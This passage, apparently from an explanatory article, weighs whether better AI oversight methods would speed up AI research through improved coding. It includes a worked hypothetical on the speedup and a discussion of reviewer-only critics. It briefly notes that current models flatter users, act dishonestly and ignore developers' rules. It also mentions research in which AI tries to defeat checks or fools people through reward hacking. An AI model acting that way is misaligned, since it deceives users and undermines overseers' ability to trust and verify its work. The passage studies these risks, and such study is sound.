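Critics also object that people may be held back from handing safety research to AI by a lack of trust rather than by the AI's lack of ability. Current models sometimes flatter users, behave dishonestly or ignore their developers' rules. The critics expect larger models to become good at research without special help, but not to become trustworthy in the same way. Faster progress would also leave less time for work that is hard to speed up, such as campaigning for a pause or developing ways to verify how much computing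 power companies use.

Coding is a poor candidate for this kind of selective acceleration because it helps people build stronger models at least as directly as it helps safety researchers. Checking code is a better candidate, since people who hand research to AI need a way to tell whether the work is sound. One commentator who is more sympathetic to scalable oversight favours experiments in which the AI actively tries to defeat the checks, and methods for detecting reward hacking by models that can fool people. The commentator expects such methods to help with systems around or somewhat above human ability, but doubts that they would work for arbitrarily powerful ones.

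### Coding and the pace of AI research

Improving a model's coding matters more to this dispute than improving its chess would, because companies use code to build AI. In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Anthropic says that its models now write much of the code used to build their successors. An oversight method that makes a model better at coding could therefore speed up work on the next model, which may code even better.

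The effect depends on how much research time goes into coding. As an invented example, suppose coding takes 40% of it and an oversight method raises the model's pass rate from 60% to 68%. If the model tries again after each failure, it needs 12% fewer attempts on average. Coding then takes about 35% of the original research time instead of 40%, and the research as a whole goes about 5% faster. Even instant, perfect coding would make the research only 1.67 times as fast, because the other 60% of the work would take as long as before.

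Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5 (September 2026) reports no sustained doubling, attributable to AI, in the pace of the company's research. This is evidence against a very large effect at one company. Smaller gains are still possible, and they could add up if each model helps build the next. The gains could also become larger if AI takes over more of the work besides coding.

Oversight is also more valuable when models write this code, because a fault in the program that filters training data or runs safety tests could affect the next model without anyone noticing. A company can get much of the benefit of better oversight without speeding up its research. In the earlier hypothetical comparison of coders, training with the critic's help avoided eight missed faults per 100 tasks. If the company instead gave the critic only to its reviewers, and they caught the same share of faults,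 it would avoid five of those eight without improving the coder.
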